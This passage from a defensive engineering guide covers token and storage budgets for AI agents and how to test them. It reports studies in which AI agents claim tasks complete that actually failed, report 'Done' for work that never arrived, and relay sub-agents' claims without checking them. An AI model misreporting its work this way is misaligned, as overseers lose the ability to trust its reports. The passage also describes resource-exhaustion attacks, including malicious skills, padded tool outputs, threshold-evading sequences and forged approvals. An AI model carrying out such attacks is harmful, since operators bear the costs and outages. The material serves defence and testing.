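An attacker who knows the growth rule can keep each increase just below its threshold. If the first input is 6,000 tokens and each return adds 9,999, the session uses about 2 million input tokens over 20 calls without triggering the rule. Zhang and colleagues built a similar attack sequence, and a separate limit on the size of each input stopped it at the third turn, after it had cost $0.103.

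A session can also use a large number of tokens in total while its use per round barely grows. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) studies ways to make online scammers' agents waste tokens. In one method, a short objection makes three cooperating agents restart their discussion. Each round used between 5,023 and 7,251 tokens, and the total after 50 rounds and 150 calls was 304,447. No single round would have looked wrong, but an alarm set at a running total of 100,000 tokens would have gone off at about round 17.

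In another method, the context grew until it reached the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens in round 15, then stayed there. Nearly nine-tenths of the 1.3 million tokens came from the 36 rounds at that maximum, when there was no growth to detect. A growth alarm therefore needs to be paired with an alarm on the session's running token total.

### When the answer is correct but the bill is not

Users are unlikely to complain about a session that gives them the right answer. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clawdrain* with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people extend with "skills", sets of instructions and programs that anyone can publish. Their malicious skill makes the agent go through several rounds of supposed verification before it receives the data the user asked for.

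The researchers tested three versions, each more demanding than the last, on three models. The table gives median input tokens per request.

| Model | Normal request | With the malicious skill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 times |

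Eight of the nine combinations returned the expected result. Claude with the most demanding version did not, and it cost about $1.01 per request instead of $0.19. An earlier version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues cite, reported increases of six to seven times, and about nine times in a configuration that failed.

The interface determines how much of the attack a user can see. A chat window may show the repeated tool calls and what the agent sent with them. A terminal that only shows progress can instead display short messages such as "Thinking", which the skill instructs the agent to produce. A scheduled run may show nothing at the time, although its usage still appears in the logs. In two traces that Dong and colleagues examined, the attack added 24 seconds with DeepSeek and 56 seconds with Gemini. They didn't test whether people notice such delays, and many users would probably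 attribute them to a slow service.

One threshold for all models works badly because their normal token usage differs. Gemini used 57,363 tokens under the mildest attack, fewer than Claude used for a normal request. An alarm at 100,000 tokens would have missed two of the three Gemini results, while an alarm at twice each model's own baseline would have flagged all nine attack results. The study reports only medians for normal requests, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests would also exceed twice the baseline.

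Watching the length of the agent's output would have revealed much less. With Gemini, output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, and most of the cost came from rereading the context on extra calls. The growth rule might also have missed the attack if no single turn added 10,000 tokens.

OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every model call, whether or not the agent uses the skill. A baseline recorded after someone has installed a wasteful skill will therefore include some of the waste. After every installation, operators should compare the new baseline with the one recorded before it.

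### The delay before a person reacts

An alarm doesn't limit usage until somebody responds, and when the context keeps growing, each minute of delay uses more tokens than the last. Suppose the 20-call session from the first section makes a call every ten seconds and an alarm goes off at call 20, after 230,000 input tokens. If someone stops the agent half an hour later, it will have made 200 calls and used 20.3 million input tokens, 88 times as many as when the alarm went off.

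Individuals can take much longer to react. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex kept reviewing the same data on his home computer while he spent two weeks in Europe. His account automatically bought credit $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day. He noticed only after he returned, when about a hundred purchases, each too small to attract attention, had added up to just under $500. An alarm on the daily total could have gone off on the first day of heavy spending, though he says he had a poor connection and wasn't checking the machine.

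Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes a software executive who happened to look at his phone in a restaurant and found that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. His account topped up automatically by $1,000 at a time without requiring his approval. In both cases, automatic payments kept the agent from running out of credit.

Some failures may happen too fast for anyone to respond in time. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case in which an accounting agent encountered a corrupted record and ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. The story is third-hand, from a company newsletter that cites a news report about a study by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, so the details are uncertain. At that rate, the agent would have spent more than $8,000 even if someone had stopped it after ten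 minutes.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how quickly people respond to alarms about agents' spending. Operators can measure their own delay by triggering a test alarm without warning, including at night, and timing how long it takes before somebody stops the test session. They can then work backwards from the loss they are willing to accept:

alarm threshold = acceptable loss − (highest spending rate × delay)

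If the acceptable loss is $50, an agent can spend at most $20 an hour, and a response takes two hours, the alarm has to go off at $10, because the agent could spend another $40 before anyone responds. If a response takes three hours, the agent could spend $60 in that time, so no alarm is early enough and the host needs a hard limit.

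## What to do when a limit is reached

A hard limit stops further resource use but may leave a task half finished. The host can then end the task, save the work and hand it to a person, continue with a cheaper model or fewer tools, extend the budget, or restart from the last point it verified. The right choice depends on what used up the budget, which the usage records should help identify.

| What used up the budget | Suitable response | Main risk |
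|---|---|---|
| A legitimate task that is larger than usual | Extend the budget after checking progress | Repeated extensions without a ceiling |
| Long or misleading content in the context | Restart from a verified point without that content | The same tool sends it again |
| One tool that keeps failing or looping | Continue without that tool | The task may need it |
| A temporary outage | Save the work and resume later | An action may have gone through before the outage |
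| Simple work on an expensive model | Continue with a cheaper model | More mistakes |
| A stolen key | Stop and revoke the key | Other applications that use the key stop too |
| Unknown | Save the work and hand it to a person | The person repeats something already done |

Switching to a cheaper model makes the remaining budget last longer, but it doesn't remove the cause of the overuse. If a tool has trapped the agent in a loop, a model at a tenth of the price can make ten times as many pointless calls for the same money. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Cost optimization is not economic authorization." The cheaper model should therefore use what is left of the old budget and not receive a new one.

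Switching models is also risky in the middle of an action such as a payment. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested what agents do when a simulated service carries out a request but its reply gets lost. Six frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of these cases, while two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

### Leaving enough to finish

An agent that learns of the limit only when the host refuses a call can't write up what it has found. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the host reports the remaining budget each time another tenth is used, and tells the agent to finish when nine-tenths is gone. If the agent doesn't finish, the host submits the latest output, which may not be the best one. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), the agent explores several lines of reasoning, and if it still has no answer when the budget is nearly gone, the host makes it answer from the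 most promising unfinished line.

A warning at 90% of the limit can come too late when the context keeps growing. With a limit of 230,000 input tokens, the 20-call session from the first section passes 90% after call 19, and the remaining 21,000 tokens cover only call 20. The operator should work out how many calls the agent needs to finish and set the warning early enough to leave tokens for them.

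A forced answer is useful when the task is to answer a question, because a partial result may still help. It is dangerous when the task changes something, because half a bank transfer or database update can be worse than none. For tasks that make changes, the host should save a record of what it has confirmed, what is still open and which limit stopped the work. It can build this record from its own logs without calling the model, even when no budget is left.

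### How a limit can help an attacker

An attacker can stop a task just by using up its budget. Suppose the 20-call session has a quota of 300,000 input tokens and normally uses 230,000. The model reads the first tool return 19 times, so about 3,700 extra tokens in that return push the session over the quota. If the host caps every return at 2,000 tokens, the attacker needs five padded returns instead of one, but the task still stops.

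Zhang and colleagues describe this as turning higher cost into a loss of availability. No fixed limit avoids the problem. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents reason for too long, notes that tight budgets cut off legitimate long tasks, while loose ones allow attacks that add a little resource use at each step.

Storage limits have the same weakness. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, someone other than its owner sent an agent repeated emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After ten emails the mail server stopped working, and the agent hadn't told its owner about the growing load.

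The host can make such attacks less useful by stopping the source of the excess usage instead of the whole task. If one tool accounts for most of the extra tokens, the host can disable it, remove its output from the context and let the agent continue with its other tools. This fails when the task depends on that tool, in which case a person has to find a replacement or wait.

An exhausted budget can also be evidence of an attack. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a budget for an agent's permissions, which an attacker could also drain. They suggest flagging it for audit if the budget runs out during an unrelated task. Similarly, if an agent that summarises meeting notes runs out of tokens, somebody should check what it was reading before raising its limit.

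### Extending the budget after verified progress

Zhang and colleagues used the 24 legitimate workflows mentioned in the section on quotas to compare a fixed budget with one that grows as the work advances. The workflows fell into six categories, and each had ten milestones that the host could check. The team ran each workflow under both policies on Mistral Small 4. The fixed policy stopped a session when its cost exceeded $0.10. The other policy started with the same cap but raised it to $0.13 after seven verified milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. A workflow counted as complete only if it reached every milestone and its final answer exactly matched the expected one.

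| | Fixed cap | Cap raised on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost divided by completed workflows | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The fixed cap saved about 1.3 cents per session but raised the cost per finished workflow by half, because the operator also paid for the nine workflows that the cap interrupted.

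The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of a larger budget. Just as many workflows might have finished under a flat cap of $0.16, which the team didn't test. Checking progress saves money when a session stalls. A thousand attack sessions that never reached the seventh milestone would cost about $100 under this policy and $160 under a flat cap of $0.16. But the trial included no attacks, and the team had switched off the other limits.

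The size of the gain is also uncertain because of the caching effect mentioned earlier. The fixed policy had run first in eight of the nine workflows that only the progress-based policy completed. In a smaller trial with a different model and provider, the progress-based policy completed 9 of 12 workflows and interrupted none. When the same actions were replayed under a fixed $0.10 cap, 7 workflows were completed.

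### Why a report of progress can't release money

In this design, neither the model nor a tool can release money by reporting progress. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a tool could have it return "milestone reached" to get the extension. Agents also misreport their progress without being attacked.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measured how agents ended their runs on websites that the researchers had altered. Four of six text-based agents declared 99–100% of these runs complete, but 54–85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. A host that paid for each declared completion would have paid mostly for failed runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A host that checked the status itself would have detected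 the failure.

Success at individual steps is weak evidence too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had put them on a different branch from the one the requested code review was tracking, so the work never reached the people waiting for it. A milestone based on passing tests would have released the money, but checking the code review itself would have prevented that.

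Agents often claim to have completed tasks they failed, and better feedback helps only a little. *RUIBench* (2026) had coding agents control robots and found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts, and 70.9% of Codex's, ended with a claim of completion. In a further test, telling the agent which actions had failed reduced the share from 87.5% to 81.2%. Delegation adds another source of unreliable reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

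The host's checks can also be wrong. Automatic checks in *RUIBench* agreed with human judgement in 88.6% of 149 cases, but in only 80% of those that involved placing an object. Even when a check confirms progress, the host should therefore grant only a fixed amount of extra resources and cap the total.

### Tasks whose progress nobody can check automatically

A host can check an order's status, but it can't easily tell whether a research report is half finished. It might count the sources the agent has opened, but an agent in a loop can open sources indefinitely. The host therefore shouldn't extend a limit automatically based on such counts, though they can help a person decide whether to extend it.

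For these tasks, the operator can set one generous budget based on past runs and require a usable draft before the budget runs out. A person then reads the draft and either accepts it, ends the task or extends the budget once. Dividing the work into parts, such as an outline followed by separate chapters, lets the reviewer stop the task earlier.

Raising the budget is often not enough for an agent to complete its task. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into reusable programs that need little compute. When the researchers let agents run past the budget, some improved substantially, but most runs still performed worse than the underlying model did when it answered directly. One agent stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. It had overlooked a warning that its reading tool had shown only part of the input file, and it delivered 49 answers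 when the task required millions.

A reviewer also needs protection from a stream of requests. Parkinson and colleagues note that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, so approval can become a habit. They propose combining related requests into one and explaining the combined request with facts from the system's records, because an attacker may control the agent's account of events. Any extra credit would cover only the approved actions in that task and would then expire. They haven't tested this design with users.

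The approval must reach the host through a channel the agent can't write to. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, includes scenarios in which a collaborator falsely claims that an engineer has approved a quota override. If the host accepts approvals only from an authenticated account, such a claim in the conversation doesn't change the budget.

### A separate pool for recovery

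Extending a session's budget lets it continue with a context that may still contain whatever caused the problem. Chen and colleagues instead set aside a recovery pool and restart the interrupted subtask with a clean context. The host fixes the pool at 10% of the run's total token cap before work begins. All subtasks share the pool, and neither successes nor restarts refill it. The host also allows at most three recovery attempts per run, counting both successful and failed ones.

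A subtask can enter recovery after it exhausts its budget, after the host detects a loop or similar anomaly, or after a temporary fault. The host then proceeds as follows:

1. It suspends ordinary work and accounts for every call still in progress.
2. It checks the business system to find out which actions took effect. It keeps the successful ones and may repeat those that it can confirm never happened. If it can't establish the outcome of an action, it doesn't repeat it.
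3. It builds a new context from the verified state and leaves out any content that it has withheld as suspect.
4. It lets the agent continue with its original permissions and deadline, and charges all model calls to the pool.
5. It applies the same completion test as before. If the subtask passes, the next one can start.

The pool has to be large enough to reserve tokens for at least one call. In the ledger example from the section on enforcement, a pool of 10,000 tokens out of a 100,000-token cap was enough because each call could produce at most 4,000 output tokens. In the experiments, the Qwen model could produce up to 16,000. A 10% pool can cover that only if the total cap is well above 160,000 tokens, because the input needs room too.

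Chen and colleagues compared the framework with and without recovery, using Qwen and averaging over four strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without recovery | Interrupted subtasks recovered | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted content that stays in the context | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| A very large tool output | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
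| Repeated false timeouts | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

Without recovery, the limits stopped the attacks from raising costs, but more than two-thirds of the tasks failed. Recovery worked best against the large output, which the attacker could inject only once per task. It worked less well against false timeouts because the errors could continue after the restart.

The comparison removed the whole recovery process, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens and how much from the clean context. The low use of the pool suggests its size wasn't the main constraint. Recovery also has limits under heavy attack. When the attacker injected content four times per task, the full framework completed 43% of tasks, while the same agent without it completed 57%.

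The host should restart from a verified step only if every earlier step has also been verified. If it has confirmed steps 1 to 4 and step 6 but not step 5, it should resume after step 4, because step 6 may depend on a faulty result from step 5. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) used this rule in its experiments on a method that requires evidence before an agent may declare itself finished. The method produced 97 properly supported completions in 132 runs, compared with 92 for an existing controller, so it didn't clearly complete more work.

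### A payment with an unknown outcome

In the timeout attack by Chen and colleagues, the false error replaced the real tool call, so the action never took place. A real timeout is harder to handle because the action may have succeeded. Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's $480 invoice. It sends the payment, the call times out, and the session reaches its token limit before the agent has marked the invoice as paid or emailed the supplier.

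The payment may never have arrived, it may have gone through with the reply lost, or the service may still be processing it. The host can't tell which from the timeout alone. If it extends the budget or restarts the agent now, the agent may find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. The host should first block further payments for this invoice and find out what happened to the original one. It can do this without the model, so the token limit doesn't matter yet.

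If the service supports the request identifiers described in the section on retries, and the host sent one with the payment, the host can safely resend the saved request with the same identifier. The host must not ask the model to write the request again, because the service may reject an identifier it has already received if the request details have changed. In Li's tests with requests that were still in progress, 432 retries with the original identifier caused no duplicates, while 68% of the 56 retries in which the first attempt had no identifier caused duplicates.

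Without an identifier, the host can look for the payment in the service's records. If the payment is there, the host marks that step as done. If it isn't, the request may still be in progress. Frontier models in Li's tests created duplicates in 56% of the cases where the original request was still in progress, typically after checking the records too early.

Waiting before checking reliably prevents duplicates only if the service specifies how long processing can take. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour avoided them in only 84%. Li also proves that no amount of checking is sufficient without a known maximum, because any rule that eventually resends a lost payment will also resend one that takes longer than the rule allows for.

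| What the host can establish | Decision |
|---|---|
| It sent an identifier that the service supports | Resend the same request with the same identifier |
| The payment appears in the records | Don't resend; continue with the remaining steps |
| No payment appears after the stated maximum time, plus any delay in the records | Resend once |
| No identifier, no payment in the records and no stated maximum | Don't resend; hand the case to a person |

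Suppose this supplier's payment service offers neither identifiers nor a maximum processing time, and its records show nothing. The host saves the case as "outcome unknown" and gives the finance team the amount, the recipient and the time of the request. It shouldn't rely on the agent to report the problem, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. If the finance team finds the payment, the host can use the recovery pool to update the invoice and send the email. If the bank confirms that it has cancelled or never received the request, a person can authorise one new payment.

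## Testing the controls together

A control that acts early can hide a fault in another. In the 60 long workflows mentioned in the section on timeouts, the spending limit seemed harmless because the original step cap ended every run first. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the cap, the spending limit interrupted seven runs. All 60 finished when they also switched off the spending limit.

An operator therefore has to test the complete set of controls and then take it apart. A workable procedure has five steps:

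1. Look for anything the agent can store or spend that no limit covers.
2. Run legitimate tasks with every control on, including the longest tasks the agent has to handle.
3. Run each kind of resource exhaustion at rising strength, with and without the controls.
4. Remove one control at a time and repeat the attacks.
5. Try attacks designed by someone who knows every threshold.

Most of these steps waste resources on purpose, so the tester needs a separate provider account with a low spending cap, and copies of the tools that can't affect real customers or files.

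### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Everything an attack uses, up to and including the last call before the host stops it | Leaving out the last call, which is usually the largest |
| Task success | Share of all started tasks whose result passes an independent check | Counting only the tasks that ran to the end |
| False interruptions | Share of legitimate tasks that a control stops before they are complete | Including many tasks too short to reach any limit |
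| Overhead | Extra tokens, money and time on legitimate tasks | Leaving out helper calls and recovery calls |

If the host stops the 20-call session from the first section after ten calls, the session has used 65,000 input tokens. The tenth call accounts for 11,000 of them, so a tester who left it out would underreport usage by 17%. The tester also has to multiply the leakage per session by the number of sessions an attacker can start. At two cents each, 10,000 sessions cost $200, and only a cap on the user or the account limits that total.

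Task success can't replace the other measures. The attacks in *OTora* made agents use up to ten times as many reasoning tokens while their accuracy stayed close to normal. Leakage isn't enough on its own either, because a host that refuses every call has no leakage.

If the controls falsely interrupt none of n independent tasks, the true rate of false interruptions could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% therefore takes about 60 tasks without a false interruption, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

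### Finding paths without a limit

The program by Hou and colleagues, described in the section on timeouts, searches source code for unlimited loops. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, which Luo, Dai and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, describes AgentDoS, a similar tool for memory and disk space. AgentDoS found the 36 vulnerabilities mentioned in the first section.

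AgentDoS first searches the agent's source code for operations that take up memory or disk space, such as adding an item to a list or writing a file. Next, it works out when the agent releases the data that each operation stores, because this determines how to test the operation. It then discards the operations that users can't influence and those that already have a size check. It found 2,025 operations that needed testing in 20 open-source agents.

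| When the agent releases the data | Share of operations | What the test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| After one exchange with the user | 77.3% | Make one very large request |
| When the chat session ends | 14.1% | Make many requests in one session |
| Never | 8.6% | Start many sessions |

Limits on single requests and sessions don't stop data from accumulating when the agent never releases it, which is easy to overlook. One agent limited the exchanges per session and gave each download 30 seconds, enough for a file of about 300 megabytes. But it never deleted the files, and anyone could start another session. 34 such downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk. In the five best-known agents, 37.9% of the operations that kept data permanently belonged to tools such as downloaders. The other 62.1% served the developers, mostly for logging.

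In its second stage, AgentDoS runs the agent. A language model writes requests meant to reach each operation, and the program revises them according to how much memory or disk space they use. It reports a vulnerability when the agent stops responding. The team confirmed all 36 reports, from 16 of the 20 agents, by hand. Testing each agent took about six hours and $44 in model calls, so it is practical to repeat after a major change. The agents ran on the minimum hardware they required, so a larger server would take longer to exhaust.

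AgentDoS probably missed many vulnerabilities. Its reported detection rate of 94.7% means it found 36 of 38 known ones. The other two came from a manual check of 103 unflagged operations, about 5% of the total. If that sample is representative, the unflagged operations contain about 40 vulnerabilities, and AgentDoS found only around half of all vulnerabilities. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. In the same sample, the team set aside two more operations because filling the available space would take too long, over 24 hours in one example. The test allowed only 20 minutes per operation, but a real service may run for months.

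A test that only counts tokens would miss some of these faults. One popular agent kept every exchange in memory until the session ended, but by default it sent none of that history to the model. Its memory could fill up while its token use looked normal.

AgentDoS, by contrast, doesn't test token use. It also needs the source code, and its team shares it only with researchers who apply. Other operators can follow the same reasoning by hand. For each operation that stores data or consumes resources, they can write down who can trigger it, what limits its size, when the agent releases the data, and what would happen after a thousand sessions.

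Each fix needs a new test. After Luo and colleagues reported a fault in the agent AutoGPT, its developers limited each download to 100 megabytes and each run's folder to 1 gigabyte, and made the agent delete the folder after the task. Luo and colleagues consider such controls effective but didn't test how well they work. Ten runs at the same time could still fill a 10-gigabyte disk, so the total needs a limit too. The team also recommends deduplication, monitoring and quotas based on intended use, but didn't test these either.

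An attacker can also fill the storage almost to its limit, so that another user's ordinary request fails and that user seems to be at fault. To test for this, the operator can fill a disk to 95%, run a normal task, and check whether the records show who used the space.

### Legitimate tasks with every control on

The tasks for this step must be different from those the operator used to set the limits. Chen and colleagues set aside 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a public collection of simulated customer-service tasks. They compared their framework with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets, gateway or recovery. The table shows the results with the Qwen model.

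| Domain | Tasks | Success without → with the framework | Tokens per task without → with the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 45 | 87% → 84% | 277,000 → 302,200 |
| Retail | 39 | 69% → 64% | 92,800 → 90,700 |
| Airline | 20 | 90% → 100% | 94,500 → 97,000 |
| Banking | 20 | 45% → 50% | 234,500 → 187,600 |
| Small test domain | 3 | 100% → 100% | 6,100 → 3,400 |
| All | 127 | 76% → 76% | 179,400 → 179,800 |

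With a DeepSeek model, overall success rose from 83% to 86%, and average use fell from 139,300 tokens to 137,400. The controls therefore had little effect on average token use. Telecom tasks used more tokens with both models, by 9.1% and 4.6%, so an operator with mostly telecom customers would pay more. The changes in success within each domain involve too few tasks to interpret. In the airline domain, for example, a change of ten percentage points is a difference of two tasks.

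Chen and colleagues don't report how often the framework interrupted a legitimate task. A task that the host interrupted and then recovered would count as a success, so the results don't show whether the budgets met the 5% target the team used to calibrate them.

Averages can also hide a limit that stops every long task. The growth rule's low false-alarm rate, for example, comes mostly from short runs. An operator should report results for the longest 10% of tasks separately.

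### Attacks at rising strength

Chen and colleagues ran three attacks at four strengths each. In the first, they padded a single tool output with 64 to 512 kilobytes of repetitive text. In the second, they added one to four unwanted messages of 128 kilobytes each to the agent's input. In the third, they replaced one to four tool calls with false timeouts.

Raising the strength shows whether usage levels off once a limit takes effect. With the padded output, the unprotected Qwen agent's usage rose from 285,500 tokens per task at the lowest strength to 912,800 at the highest. With the framework, the average stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 at every strength.

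| Attack at its highest strength | Tokens without the framework | Tokens with it | Saving | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Unwanted messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

The savings differ mainly because the attacks added very different numbers of tokens when the agent was unprotected. The unprotected agent normally used 179,400 tokens. The padded output added 733,400, the messages 95,300 and the timeouts 38,900. With the framework, each of the three attacks added roughly 30,000. The DeepSeek results varied more, from about 28,000 to 52,000 extra tokens under the framework, but the saving was again by far the largest for the padded output.

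Padded outputs added so many tokens because they stayed in the context. At four bytes per token, 512 kilobytes is about 130,000 tokens, so the model must have processed the padding more than five times on average. Four 128-kilobyte messages contain the same amount of text but added only about an eighth as many tokens, fewer than it would take to process all four once.

A likely reason is that the team attached each message to the next model call, and the agent apparently didn't keep it for later calls. Some tasks may also have ended before receiving all four messages. Either way, this test probably understates how many resources unwanted content can use when a host keeps it.

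The false timeouts contained only 256 bytes each, so nearly all the resource use they caused came from extra calls. The tool worked again after at most four errors, so the framework could save little. A tool that never recovers could keep an unprotected agent busy until it reached the 100-step limit that both agents shared. Testers should include that case because it is the one loop breakers are designed to handle.

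The results for unwanted messages show why testing at several strengths is necessary. At the three lower strengths, the framework completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent or slightly more, and the 14-point loss appeared only at the highest strength. The framework used fewer tokens per attempt, but dividing tokens by the success rate gives 495,000 tokens per completed task with the framework and 482,000 without it.

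With 127 tasks, chance alone could move the difference between two success rates by about 12 points in either direction. The 14-point loss is probably real, but the changes of three and five points may be due to chance. The attacks followed a fixed script that didn't change when the framework interrupted a subtask.

### Removing one control at a time

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, each with several model calls, against four controls together: a limit on input size, the growth rule, the step caps and the spending limit. They ran each attack under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the controls stopped all 123 replays.

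This evidence is less varied than it looks, because the growth rule acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks and the limit on input size acted first in the other. The three settings may not be three separate tests either. Sessions in DoW-Bench can start with an input of 200 tokens or less, and for those sessions the growth rule allows 2,000 tokens of growth per turn under all three settings.

The team then removed each control in turn, using one recording of each attack type and the moderate setting. The table shows the resources each attack had used before the host stopped it.

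| Attack | All controls | Without the growth rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant padding in every return | $0.022 | $0.151 | about 7 times |
| Padding in changing formats | $0.024 | $0.100 | about 4 times |
| Tools that refer to one another | $0.128 | $0.128 | none |
| Small returns first, large ones later | $0.020 | $0.128 | about 6 times |
| Returns that prompt long outputs | $0.010 | $0.114 | about 11 times |
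| Returns that grow while the agent continues | $0.008 | $0.117 | about 15 times |

Without the growth rule, leakage rose by 4.2 to 14.7 times on five of the six types, because the host stopped them two to four turns later. The other limits still capped the loss, and the worst case cost 15 cents, compared with $3.40 for the most expensive session without controls.

Removing any of the other three controls changed nothing in these recordings. The growth rule usually acted before they could, so this result doesn't show that they are useless. With the tools that refer to one another, removing any single control made no difference, so at least two controls must have reached their thresholds on the same turn. One was the spending limit, because $0.128 is above its $0.10 threshold.

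To measure the backup controls, a tester should keep the growth rule off while removing the other controls one at a time. The published comparison never removes more than one control at once.

A recording also can't adapt to the controls, whereas a tool in a live attack could detect that sessions end after a 3,000-token return and send 1,900 tokens next time. A replay ends when a control acts, so it measures leakage but not whether the user's task could still have succeeded.

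Nobody outside the team can currently repeat the replays, because Zhang and colleagues withheld their code and data over the risk of misuse. Of the 80 files of recorded runs they had kept, 28 contained only summaries and could not be used for replays. Their paper and the one by Chen and colleagues are preprints, whereas the AgentDoS study was peer-reviewed for a conference.

### Attacks built around the thresholds

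The recordings barely tested three of the four controls, so Zhang and colleagues used the controls' thresholds to build the seven attack sequences mentioned in the section on timeouts.

| What the sequence does | Sequences | Control that acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Grows quickly, as a check on the growth rule | 1 | Growth rule |
| Starts large and grows by just under the permitted amount | 1 | Limit on input size |
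| Keeps growth low while adding more steps | 4 | Step caps |
| Produces long outputs with little growth in input | 1 | Spending limit |

Together, the seven sequences triggered every control, and none cost more than $0.105. The team calculated these results offline, without a model. They show that the limits make up for one another's gaps in theory, but not that a malicious tool could steer a real agent so precisely.

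Two small live trials suggest that this is difficult but possible. In five sessions with a Mistral model, the attack began with an input of about 9,000 tokens. The input then grew by up to 11,431 tokens in a turn, overshooting the growth rule's threshold of 10,000. The limit on input size stopped all five sessions on the second turn.

In five sessions on another provider, Cerebras, the largest increase was 8,486 tokens, which the growth rule allows. The spending limit stopped these sessions after an average of $0.008, but only because the team had lowered it to $0.006 for the trial. Under the usual limit of $0.10, the sessions would probably have continued.

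An operator can build similar tests with a simulated tool instead of a malicious one. For each limit, the tool keeps usage just below the threshold, and the tester records which limit triggers next and how much the session has used by then. If none triggers before the run ends, the tester has found another way to use resources that no limit stops.

Each of the seven sequences covers only one session, so the tests should also include attacks spread over several sessions, to check that the cap on each user's total stops an attacker who stays below every session limit. Limiting the request rate may not be enough, because the long-output attack by Li and colleagues remained effective under strict rate limits.

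### Live runs

The 25 live attack sessions mentioned in the section on enforcement are a better test than replays or calculations of whether a control acts in time in a working system. Zhang and colleagues' sessions covered five attack types and five combinations of provider and model. The growth rule and the step caps stopped 23 of them, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two before they reached the team's controls.

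Those two sessions don't show how well the team's controls work, and the protection could disappear if the operator changed providers. A tester should therefore record which control ended each session. The team's controls stopped all 23 sessions that reached them, but with such a small sample, the true share of missed attacks could be as high as 12%.

In a separate live test with a Mistral model and an MCP tool server, the controls stopped all ten attack sessions and let all 20 benign tasks finish. The benign tasks had only four steps each, and even for tasks that short, the rate of false interruptions could be up to 15% by the 3/n rule.

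The checks add almost no delay. All four took a median of 4.4 microseconds on the team's machine, excluding the time to count tokens. If a host has to run a tokenizer before every call, that would add more delay than the checks do.

### When the host is faulty

Both preprints assume that the host works correctly. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude a compromised host, incorrect token counts and calls that bypass the gateway. But faults in the tools that track and limit usage are common in Khan's catalogue. An operator can deliberately cause the most likely of these faults and see how the controls respond.

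| Fault | How to cause it | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing usage record | Have a simulated provider leave out the token counts | Keeps the whole reservation instead of recording zero |
| Output limit that never reaches the provider | Ask for a long answer with a limit of 50 tokens | Stops the answer at 50 tokens |
| Crash during a call | End the host program before the reply arrives | Restores the old balance and the open reservation |
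| Simultaneous requests | Start ten sub-agents with enough budget for one call | Admits one call and refuses nine |
| Call that bypasses the host | Try to contact the provider from the agent's container | Blocks the connection |

The output limit is the easiest control to test, since it takes only one call. The test is worth repeating after every framework update, in case the new version silently drops the setting.
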